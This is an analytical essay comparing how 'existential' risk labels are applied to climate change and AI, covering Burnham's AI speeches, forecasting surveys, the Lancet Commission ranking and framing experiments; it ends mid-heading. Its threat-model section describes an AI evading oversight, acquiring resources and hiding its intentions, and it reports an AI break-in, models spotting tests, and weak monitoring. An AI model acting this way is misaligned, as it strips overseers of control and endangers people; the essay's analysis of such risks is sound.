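Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, used stronger language than his minister. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that governments had to listen to the industry's own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report of the speech. Ahmed reports that he called the frontier laboratories a "multiplier of risk". He offered Britain as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", as quoted in Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. A few hours earlier, President Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". Burnham also used the speech to announce a British-American partnership on AI in defence and a centre to counter disinformation, as Stan (2026) notes in *'Rise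 to this moment'*. He thus sought both limits on AI to protect humanity and more military use of it to protect Britain.

Burnham returned to the subject on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives part of the transcript. Liam Byrne, whose committee had published a report on AI safety a fortnight earlier, asked about companies beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". In reply, Burnham cited a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute. Downing Street published the letter that afternoon.

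The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote in the letter that they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They expected "potentially significant consequences for harm". They also wrote, as quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might become available only once it was under way.

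The letter calls the harm "significant", a milder word than the Bletchley Declaration's "catastrophic", but it is much more specific about the cause. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI was already being used to build the next models, and explained why this process might move faster than oversight. They also repeated a worry about warning signs that the Lords committee had raised nearly three years earlier. The committee had asked the institute to find such signs, and the institute's directors were now telling the prime minister that the clearest ones might arrive too late.

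Burnham called this a "dangerous tipping point" and said that nations must "draw a line in the sand": humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wanted agreement on four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks;
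- AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham plans to put them to the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain leads in 2027. He hopes its leaders will sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He added that it was not "all doom", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and accepted that the world could not wait until then to act.

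Most of the interim measures Burnham announced concerned hacking. The week before, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature showed that the attackers had used AI. He ordered an investigation and a review of defences across government, and promised to reconsider whether new cybersecurity rules should cover public services. These are sensible responses to the attack. But people using AI to carry out an attack is misuse, and it isn't evidence about whether AI will soon improve itself beyond human control. By presenting the two dangers together, Burnham made the more speculative one seem better established.

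To address loss of control itself, he created a cabinet committee, which he will chair, and he otherwise relies on the compact. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on this but needs support from the United States and China. The White House has reportedly warned G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to global rules. Because ministers have put the international agreement first, a promise from their 2024 manifesto now depends partly on a president who calls the danger a hoax. A British law would at least bind companies that operate in Britain, including Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

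### A climate emergency without emergency powers

British MPs used a stronger word for climate change, and used it earlier. On 1 May 2019 the House of Commons approved a motion from Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader of the opposition, to declare "an environment and climate emergency". It passed without a recorded vote, so no MP had to take a side in public. In the motion, MPs asked the government to reach net zero, the point at which the country removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits, before 2050. The motion had no legal force, and MPs did not ask ministers to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's law for emergencies, which allows ministers to make temporary regulations without waiting for Parliament.

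Eight weeks after the emergency motion, Parliament raised its legally binding target for cutting emissions by 2050 from at least 80 percent of 1990 levels to 100 percent. The motion probably made this change easier, but it did not start the process. Ministers had asked their official climate advisers about a tighter target in October 2018, and the advisers recommended net zero the day after the motion passed. The motion would also have achieved much less without the Climate Change Act of 2008, which gave MPs a legal target to amend and has no equivalent for AI.

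Even a target set in law depends on continued party support. The Conservatives were in government when Parliament adopted the net zero target, but in November 2026 their leader, Kemi Badenoch, ordered the party's candidates to sign a "covenant" that includes scrapping it.

### Acute and chronic risks

Officials, meanwhile, were sorting risks by how quickly they do harm. The National Risk Register, the source of the Lords' scale, is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers acute risks, sudden events that need an emergency response, such as a flood, a heatwave or a terrorist attack. Officials estimate the likelihood and damage of a reasonable worst case for each one. They look two years ahead for malicious acts and five years ahead for everything else, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted. Chronic risks weaken a country more slowly. The 2023 register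 classed both climate change and AI as chronic, and in July 2025 the government published a separate analysis of 26 chronic risks.

The division makes practical sense, because a fire brigade can train for a flood but not for a century of warming. However, it means the register scores floods without scoring the warming that makes them more frequent, and a five-year window excludes most of the harm that Australia's assessment projected for 2050.

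AI fits the division between acute and chronic risks no better, and the Lords conceded that it might be both. The attack on the pensions department was an acute risk, while growing dependence on systems nobody understands is a chronic one. Loss of control could build up for years without any event that would appear in a risk register, and then happen in a few days.

### Ecosystem collapse as a national security assessment

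In January 2026 the government published an assessment of how worldwide species loss and ecosystem collapse would affect British national security. Warming is one cause of such collapse, along with farming, pollution and overfishing, so this was not strictly a climate assessment. The government released it only after Green Alliance, an environmental think tank, requested it under freedom of information law.

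The analysts judged that every ecosystem they considered critical to Britain was on a path to collapse, meaning an irreversible loss of function. These ecosystems included the Amazon and Congo rainforests, the northern forests of Russia and Canada, the Himalayas, and the coral reefs and mangroves of South East Asia. The analysts saw a "realistic possibility" that some would start to collapse by 2030. In UK intelligence assessments, this phrase means a chance of roughly 40 to 50 percent.

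The link to security is largely through food. Britain imports about 40 percent of its food. If distant forests no longer regulate rainfall, harvests fail in several regions at once, prices rise, and countries compete for the remaining supply. Migration and conflict become more likely, and a country that cannot feed itself from its own land has few alternatives. This is a threat multiplier argument that includes the intermediate steps. It is about the security and prosperity of the United Kingdom, not human extinction.

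The analysts' warning about ecosystem collapse is also better supported than the Commons declaration of 2019, because they specified which ecosystems they meant, when collapse might begin and how confident they were. The AI Security Institute's directors could describe a mechanism to the prime minister and be frank about their uncertainty, but they could not give a date. Ecologists have watched forests and reefs decline for decades, but nobody has yet observed an AI system improve itself without human help.

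## What evidence stands behind each label

People who call climate change or AI "existential" often treat three claims as one: that serious harm is likely, that a catastrophe is possible, and that human extinction is possible. Each needs its own evidence. A count of deaths, failed harvests or hacked computers is enough to show serious harm. Showing that a catastrophe is possible requires describing a chain of events that could kill a large part of humanity, with reasons to think each event would lead to the next. Extinction is harder to show. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, the disaster would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave the few survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about it and respond in time.

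"Catastrophe" means little without a threshold, and published thresholds differ enormously. On the scale that the Lords committee borrowed, anything above 1,000 deaths is catastrophic. A 2011 book that Bostrom co-edited proposed a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) requires the loss of a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption of systems such as the food supply, and calls the loss of a tenth "global decimation". With about 8 billion people alive, its death threshold for catastrophe is about two million times the one on the Lords committee's scale. The RAND study for the Department of Homeland Security (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the subject without a number, as events that significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide.

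### What measurements and models show about warming

In 2024 the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above its preindustrial level for the first time, according to the University of Washington's *Warnings and Opportunities on Climate and Health*. The Paris agreement's 1.5°C goal refers to the long-term average, so one hot year does not breach it. No comparable measurement exists for the more extreme claims about climate change or AI.

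The Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, estimates that heat now contributes to 546,000 deaths a year. Its announcement, *Climate change inaction being paid for in millions of lives every year* (2025), reports that the rate of heat-related deaths has risen by 23 percent since the 1990s. The increase is more relevant here than the total, because heat killed people before the planet warmed. The announcement also attributes 2.5 million deaths a year to air pollution from fossil fuels. Those deaths are a strong reason to burn less coal and oil, but they aren't evidence about warming, because the smoke would kill people even if carbon dioxide had no effect on temperature.

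To project future warming, scientists have to estimate how much greenhouse gas people will emit and how strongly the climate will respond. They summarize the response as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. As an approximation:

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

Here ΔT is the eventual warming from carbon dioxide, S is the sensitivity, C is the concentration of the gas and C₀ is the preindustrial concentration. Today's concentration is about 1.5 times C₀. That would eventually cause about 1.75°C of warming if S is 3°C and about 2.6°C if S is 4.5°C, so the same emissions can lead to quite different temperatures.

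The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses the science, gives 3°C as its best estimate of climate sensitivity and 2.5 to 4°C as the likely range. Very high values are more probable than very low ones, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Kemp and colleagues put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C at 18 percent. This looks somewhat high, since the IPCC also considers it at least 90 percent likely that the value is between 2 and 5°C. But even a few percent is a far higher chance of failure than engineers would accept for a bridge.

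Projections of warming by 2100 now cluster below 3°C. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carried out all their pledges. Three years earlier, Kemp and colleagues cited a range of 2.1 to 3.9°C for the path the world was then on. The 5°C that Spratt gave the Australian senators in 2018 is well above all of these figures.

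Impact studies estimate the harm that warming would cause. In the four most important maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7 percent at 2°C of warming to 86 percent at 4°C, according to a study that Kemp and colleagues cite. They also estimated how many people would live where the annual average temperature exceeds 29°C. About 30 million people live in such places now, mostly in the Sahara and along the Gulf, and 2 billion could by around 2070. That projection assumes medium-high emissions and fast population growth, and it doesn't account for people leaving the hottest areas.

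The evidence that climate change does serious harm, and will do more, is about as strong as evidence about the future can be. Australia's 2025 assessment and the 2021 US intelligence estimate are both based on it, and their conclusions do not depend on the possibility of catastrophe.

### The argument of *Climate Endgame*

Kemp and colleagues argue that scientists have neglected the worst cases of warming, and that this neglect is itself dangerous. They do not claim that warming will probably end civilization. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, describe climate change as "one of the most empirically well-studied risks", but researchers have published far more on 1.5 and 2°C of warming than on 3°C or more, which IPCC reports cover less than its likelihood would justify. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 9 percent discussed more extreme effects or systemic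 risks such as famine and conflict. By 2022 the IPCC had published fourteen special reports, none of them on catastrophic climate change.

Kemp and colleagues say extreme climate change is understudied because the Paris targets drew research towards the temperatures governments had chosen, and because scientific culture discourages sounding alarmist. The IPCC's consensus process strengthens that caution. Extreme cases are also harder to study, because the harm depends as much on how people react as on the weather.

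They give four reasons to take a catastrophe seriously.

- Changes in climate contributed to the fall of some earlier societies and to all five of the great mass extinctions.
- Warming could set off other disasters, such as a war between major powers or an epidemic.
- Many smaller failures, in food, water and finance, could happen at once and reinforce one another, as bank failures did in 2007 and 2008.
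- A warmer world might be unable to recover from a separate disaster, such as a nuclear war.

The historical evidence is weaker than it first appears. Mass extinctions unfolded over thousands of years, and Kemp and colleagues warn against drawing simple lessons from premodern societies, which could not ship grain across an ocean when a harvest failed. Modern trade protects people against a local shock, but it can also spread a large one. The remaining three reasons all describe climate change as an extreme threat multiplier, and Kemp and colleagues use almost exactly that phrase. Warming would matter by contributing to a war, a plague or a financial collapse, and the size of the disaster would depend largely on how fragile societies already were.

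One modelling study suggests that the low clouds that shade much of the ocean could break up at a carbon dioxide concentration of around 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, adding some 8°C of warming. Reaching that concentration would take very high emissions over many decades or large natural releases, and the modellers stress that the result is uncertain. If the clouds did break up, though, it would come closer to an extinction mechanism than anything else in the climate literature.

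Several critics doubt that warming could end humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill both concluded that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. He adds that the IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity makes the hottest scenarios less likely. Kemp and colleagues conceded in 2022 that falling renewable energy prices have also lowered projected emissions. *Low-Energy Fridays*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, goes further and states that there is "no evidence that humanity's existence is at stake".

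Studies of simultaneous crop failure, tipping points and lethal heat are evidence that some of the steps from warming to human extinction could happen. They don't show that all of them would, and nobody has convincingly traced the full sequence from a plausible temperature to the death of the last survivors in the cooler parts of the world. A fair reading is that catastrophe is possible at high warming, though nobody has estimated its probability well, and that extinction is much harder to support.

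Kemp and colleagues think policymakers should plan for the worst even without probabilities. One method they mention is the minimax rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Insurance works on a similar idea, but the rule is hard to apply to remedies that carry their own risks. One proposed emergency measure, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might improve the typical outcome. But if a war or breakdown stopped the spraying, decades of suppressed warming could arrive abruptly. A planner using minimax has to compare two disasters that no one has measured. The rule is even less helpful if the worst outcome of every option is extinction.

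### What climate scientists mean by "existential"

Kemp and colleagues avoid the term "existential risk". They call the usual definition "deeply ambiguous" because it depends on which futures one thinks humanity ought to have, and they prefer to count deaths. Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) keep the term in *The existential risk space of climate change* and try to improve its definition.

Researchers found that the IPCC had hardly used the word "existential". It does not appear in the panel's fifth assessment, completed in 2014. In the 2022 volume on impacts, the scientists used it mainly for small islands and low coasts, for losses to which people cannot adapt, and for the damage that relocation does to identity and citizenship. None of the panel's "key risks" amounts to a threat to human civilization. Politicians and campaigners apply the word to dangers that the IPCC rates only "high"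 or "very high". Many campaigners use it to demand fundamental change in society rather than to predict extinction, so this use is not in itself dishonest. But a minister who cites the IPCC for an existential threat to humanity is mistaken, because the panel has not made that judgement.

Huggel and colleagues propose that a risk is existential if it threatens the existence of a person, a community, a state or humanity. They distinguish by severity between threats to survival and threats to basic human needs such as food and shelter. Damage to well-being alone normally doesn't count. A complete description would also include the processes involved, the systems affected, and the magnitude, area, timing and probability.

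The existential risk to an atoll can be described fairly fully. Over decades, rising seas and salty groundwater threaten a community and its state, and basic needs fail before anyone drowns. For humanity as a whole, most of these details are missing or disputed. For example, losing the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would raise the sea by about 10 metres and flood land where hundreds of millions of people or more now live, but it would probably take centuries or millennia. Huggel and colleagues note that whether this threatens those people's existence depends on how they use that time.

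The scheme is clearly better than the word "existential" alone, but it is very permissive. Because the subject can be one person, a heatwave that kills a single pensioner counts as an existential threat. Most of the information is in the six further details, which speakers are likely to leave out. R Street starts from nearly the same definition but opposes alarm. It accepts that climate change is existential for certain low-lying countries but denies that it is for humanity. A campaigner and a critic can therefore use the definition equally well, as long as each says whose existence is at stake.

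### Why AI has no track record to count

Astronomers can credibly estimate the probability of at least one extinction threat, an asteroid impact. They have tracked about 95 percent of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and Ord puts the chance that one will hit the Earth in the next hundred years at roughly 1 in 120,000. His estimate is based on known orbits and a long record of craters.

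Nobody can estimate the risk of a global AI disaster from the historical record. No AI system has ever caused one, and the absence of such disasters before computers existed is not evidence about the risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that for unprecedented developments in general, researchers mainly have experts' subjective judgement, and that where several trends interact, even the scenarios are hard to specify. He concludes that we "must fumble in the dark with what we have". For AI, the available evidence consists of capability tests, observed misbehaviour, threat models and expert opinion.

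Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers might ask it to break into a practice network or plan the production of a pathogen, and compare its performance with that of a skilled person. Success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt, extra tools or more computing time may bring out an ability the testers missed. Harm also requires an opportunity, and either a person who misuses the model or a tendency in the model to act harmfully. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Bengio led, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes the tests less reliable.

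Misbehaviour outside the laboratory is harder to dismiss. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest case so far, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often such misbehaviour happens. Nobody knows how many similar runs ended harmlessly or how many others went unnoticed.

In its risk report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment in October as *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims.

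METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The agreement is reassuring for 2026 but much less so for later years. If the models are safe because they lack ability, the reassurance weakens as models become more capable. The case for low climate sensitivity, by comparison, doesn't weaken when emissions rise. METR's review also covers only one company and depends on what that company was willing to show.

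### The steps from misbehaviour to extinction

A threat model sets out how a disaster could happen. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three that researchers have proposed for AI. People might use AI to wage far more destructive wars. It might speed up other dangerous research, especially in biology, beyond what governments can manage. People might also lose control of a system with superhuman planning ability, the pathway most directly linked to extinction.

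1. Developers build a system that plans better than people do, and let it act with little supervision.
2. Its goals differ from what they intended.
3. It treats human oversight as an obstacle and gets around it.
4. It acquires enough money, computing power and physical equipment that people can no longer stop it.
5. It pursues its goals in a way that leaves no room for human life, for example by remaking the Earth's environment, without needing to hate anyone.

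The first step is a forecast, and AI has advanced fast enough that many researchers expect such systems within years. There is evidence for weaker versions of the second and third steps, including the July attack. There is only argument for the fourth and fifth. A sceptic can reasonably ask why people would fail to cut the power, or why the system would need everyone dead. Those who take the threat seriously reply that a system able to plan better than its opponents would hide its intentions until they could not respond. This reply is coherent but hard to test beforehand, because a dangerous system hiding its intentions would behave as well as a harmless one.

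As with AI, researchers have measured the early steps in the climate chain, from emissions to heat and from heat to poor harvests, but the later steps, from poor harvests to the collapse of states worldwide, are conjecture. Physicists can say how fast the early climate steps are happening. The early AI steps may be happening faster, but researchers have far less idea by how much.

Where evidence is lacking, researchers survey one another. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers, in which between 37.8 and 51.4 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The percentage varied with the wording of the question, so respondents are unlikely to have had a precise figure in mind. The survey also didn't measure how good AI researchers are at forecasting, which is a separate skill from building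 AI.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known individual estimates. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, including one in ten from AI that is not aligned with human values and one in a thousand from climate change. He offered these figures as orders of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that critics think even the climate figure is too high. A 2008 survey of specialists in global catastrophes found a similar total, a 19 percent chance of extinction before 2100. This agreement is weak evidence, because the people studying the subject are few, read each other's work, and often took it up because they were already worried.

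### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to deal with that problem by bringing in outsiders. In 2022 it asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in predicting events, to estimate the chances of various disasters by 2100. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-founded the institute, had identified the superforecasters in earlier research funded by American intelligence (Anderson 2026, *Is The World Ending?*). Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, argued with one another for months, and could win money for accurate predictions and persuasive reasons.

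The institute's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Its median forecasts for 2100 follow.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
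| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts thought extinction through AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap, which is perhaps the most informative result. It suggests that the two groups disagreed about how to reason where there are no facts, rather than that either lacked facts the other had. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, and human extinction never has, while experts start from how AI could cause it and ask what would prevent that.

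Each habit has a weakness. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that people could check within a few years, and no one has a track record on questions about 2100. The experts know the technology, but people who find AI frightening are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Both groups also answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the table doesn't reflect that release or the events of 2026. The July break-in should probably raise both figures somewhat, though the two groups would disagree about how much.

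Later estimates from inside the industry are higher. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Elon Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 percent. Anderson lists these alongside Dario Amodei's 25 percent, but Amodei was speaking of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that people would survive. Their firms sell AI and compete with one another. None of the three explained a calculation, so their numbers are best read as a measure of how worried they are.

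The tournament included separate extinction forecasts for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes such as asteroids, but not for climate change. So there is no climate figure to compare with the one for AI, which matters for the most prominent study that used the results.

### The Lancet Commission on global threats to health

In October 2026 a commission of health researchers convened by *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published a ranking of the threats to human health this century. Its leaders were Natalia Kanem, a physician and former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, a physician and health economist at the University of Washington. The organizers had planned to present the ranking in February at the Munich Security Conference, according to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, but it came out at a health summit in Berlin.

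The Lancet Commission defined a threat broadly, as one of the largest causes of future health loss that policy could still change. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the researchers modelled a plausible best and worst course for each threat from 2025 to 2100 and measured the difference in disability-adjusted life-years. Each unit is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. COVID-19 led to the loss of roughly 500 million such years.

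They arranged the results as a pyramid. Two threats with "extinction potential" are at the top: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to create biological weapons. Fifteen "major catastrophic threats" are below them, each of which could cause the loss of more than a billion healthy years of life. Climate change is one of the fifteen, along with air pollution, pandemics, conventional war, smoking, high blood pressure, obesity and poor schooling. A wider group of lesser causes forms the base.

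*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that obesity had the largest avoidable burden, 23.1 billion healthy years. For climate change, *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) gives a difference of 1.89 billion healthy years between high and low emissions, which is nearly four times the burden of the COVID-19 pandemic and about a twelfth of the figure for obesity. Adding these burdens together would be misleading, because the same person can suffer from several of the causes.

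The pyramid's levels rest on different kinds of evidence, so it does not prove that AI is a greater danger than climate change. The researchers modelled the fifteen threats from data on disease and death. They had no history to model for the top level, so they relied on expert opinion and on the 2022 tournament, whose figures of 0.4 and 3 percent for AI reappear in the report. AI outranks climate change in the part of the study with the least evidence, and the tournament's forecasters never gave a number for climate.

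The commission's method also suits some effects of warming better than others. According to Cribb, the lost years come from heat, air pollution, malnutrition, floods and storms. Conventional war is a separate threat in the pyramid, and the calculation stops in 2100, before most of the sea-level rise. Kemp and colleagues were mainly concerned with wars, simultaneous failures and the far future. The commission therefore gives a sound estimate of serious harm from climate change but little evidence about catastrophe.

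Its label for the AI risk is "malicious" AI, but Cribb quotes a passage in which the researchers include loss of control over AI that forms its own subgoals, which can happen without a malicious person. The tournament's figure covered extinction through AI of every kind, so the label is narrower than the figure listed under it.

The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century. It also left out "mirror life", artificial bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. Leaving out mirror life was defensible, but nobody has built a superintelligence that could disempower humanity either, and the commission seems to have included that risk because there were forecasts to cite.

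Press accounts of the study differ. Cribb writes that experts and forecasters together put the risk of extinction from AI at 10 percent. Anderson gives 3 percent for experts, which is the safer figure because it matches the tournament's own report. Cribb also describes climate change as a third extinction risk, after 2100, which neither Anderson nor Dockrill mentions. The commission was more cautious than the headlines. It called its conclusion on the two extinction threats "tenuous", and Kanem spoke of a "non-zero" risk.

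### How one uncertain number decides the ranking

People often compare dangers by multiplying the probability of each by the number of people it would kill. The result is the expected number of deaths, an average over all possible outcomes. In an invented example that describes neither climate change nor AI, one danger would kill 1 percent of the world's 8 billion people and the other would kill everyone.

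| Danger | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited disaster | 20% | 80 million | 16 million |
| Extinction, higher estimate | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |
| Extinction, lower estimate | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |

Extinction is five times as important as the limited disaster if its chance is 1 percent, equally important at 0.2 percent, and half as important at 0.1 percent. Past disasters might help a government judge whether the chance of the limited disaster is 20 percent or 10 percent, but it cannot determine from observation whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 0.1 percent. After months of discussion, the estimates of the groups in the 2022 tournament still differed by a factor of eight.

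Real dangers are also harder to separate, because a limited disaster might have a small chance of growing into something much worse. If the limited disaster had a 0.05 percent chance of causing extinction, that would add 4 million expected deaths, a quarter of the original total. *Climate Endgame* relies on this arithmetic. An unlikely extreme can account for a large part of a danger's expected harm, so leaving it out because it's hard to estimate amounts to counting it as zero.

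The comparison so far counts only people now alive. If we also count 10 billion people who would otherwise be born over the next century, extinction would mean the loss of 18 billion lives instead of 8 billion. Even at a 0.1 percent chance, the expected loss would be 18 million, slightly more than the limited disaster's 16 million. This result assumes that the population recovers quickly from the limited disaster. If it stayed 1 percent smaller, there would be 100 million fewer births over the century, which at a 20 percent chance adds 20 million to the expected loss. The limited disaster's expected loss would then be 36 million, compared with 18 million for extinction. The possibility of recovery matters as much as the number of dead, as it does in Bostrom's definition.

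If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives are included, people alive today are a tiny share of the total. Extinction would then outweigh the limited disaster at any probability above about 1.6 in a billion, again assuming that humanity recovers from the limited disaster. No expert can tell such a probability from one a hundred times larger or smaller. A government that accepted the whole calculation would have to rank almost any conceivable extinction threat above almost any harm that is certain to happen.

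Many people reject that conclusion, and caring less about the future is only one reason. Critics whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites argue that focusing on hypothetical lives can divert attention from catastrophes that marginalised and indigenous peoples already suffer, and that stakes this high could be used to excuse authoritarian rule or pre-emptive war. A less extreme position is to count future people but give little weight to probabilities without evidence, though deciding where to draw the line still takes a good deal of judgement.

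Counting future generations doesn't automatically favour AI over climate change. Any real chance that warming could lead to extinction, or prevent recovery from some other disaster, would grow in importance by the same enormous factor. Ranking the two risks still requires a probability for each. Ord estimates one in ten for AI and one in a thousand for climate change, but if his figure for AI is a hundred times too high, the two risks are equal.

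## What the labels do to public priorities and budgets

Campaigners and ministers who call a danger "existential" usually hope the word will win attention and money. Their critics often agree that it will, and worry that other priorities will lose out. Experiments can show how readers react to such a label, but its effect on budgets is harder to isolate because governments rarely change one thing at a time.

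### Whether extinction headlines distract people

People who study AI's present harms, such as biased software and deepfake pornography, have long argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the "distraction hypothesis". They tested the hypothesis in three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

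One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Depending on the study, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

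| Rating | Study | Scale | Change in points | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | no |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | no |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | no |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | narrowly missed |
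| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | no |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | no |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | no |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four would look like real effects by chance alone. The only result that resembles distraction, the fall of 0.42 points in May, did not recur in the larger June study. Whichever headlines they read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

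This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because participants could rate one danger higher without rating another lower, while a minister with a fixed budget cannot spend more on one danger without spending less on something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

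Government actions give mixed evidence on whether the labels displace present harms. In October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as weapons. In February 2025 Britain's AI institute dropped bias from its work, and ministers justified this by the need to concentrate on weapons and crime. In that case the "security" label, rather than the "existential" one, displaced a present harm.

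Extinction warnings may also mobilize fewer people than campaigners hope. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work in campaigning, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilization because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits the experiments, in which the headlines raised belief in AI's destructive capability by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is a real change of opinion, but a shift that small leads few people to protest or switch their vote. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners a concrete example to cite.

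### "Security" and "emergency" in climate news

Researchers have run similar experiments on climate change for longer, and some labels backfired. In December 2010 Myers, Nisbet and colleagues gave 1,127 American adults one of three news articles presenting climate change as a danger to the environment, to public health or to national security. They had sorted participants into six groups, from people alarmed about warming to people who dismissed it. They reported in *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012) that the health article was most likely to produce feelings that go with support for action. The security article seemed to make doubtful and dismissive readers angry.

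Those readers are roughly the audience that retired admirals and generals were supposed to win over. The finding casts doubt on the assumption that conservatives will accept climate policy once it is presented as a security matter, but it isn't conclusive. Six groups and three articles make eighteen combinations, with about 63 people in each on average, so the evidence of anger among the doubtful comes from rather few people. An article about security may also affect people differently from a speech by an admiral.

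Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested the terms "climate crisis" and "climate emergency", which some news organizations had begun to prefer to "climate change", in otherwise identical news stories. The choice of term made almost no difference to readers' engagement with the issue, and "climate emergency" made the news slightly less credible to them. Any effect of the emergency motion that British MPs passed in 2019 was therefore probably greater on politicians, who could be reminded that the Commons had approved it, than on newspaper readers.

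### What $2 trillion of climate finance counts

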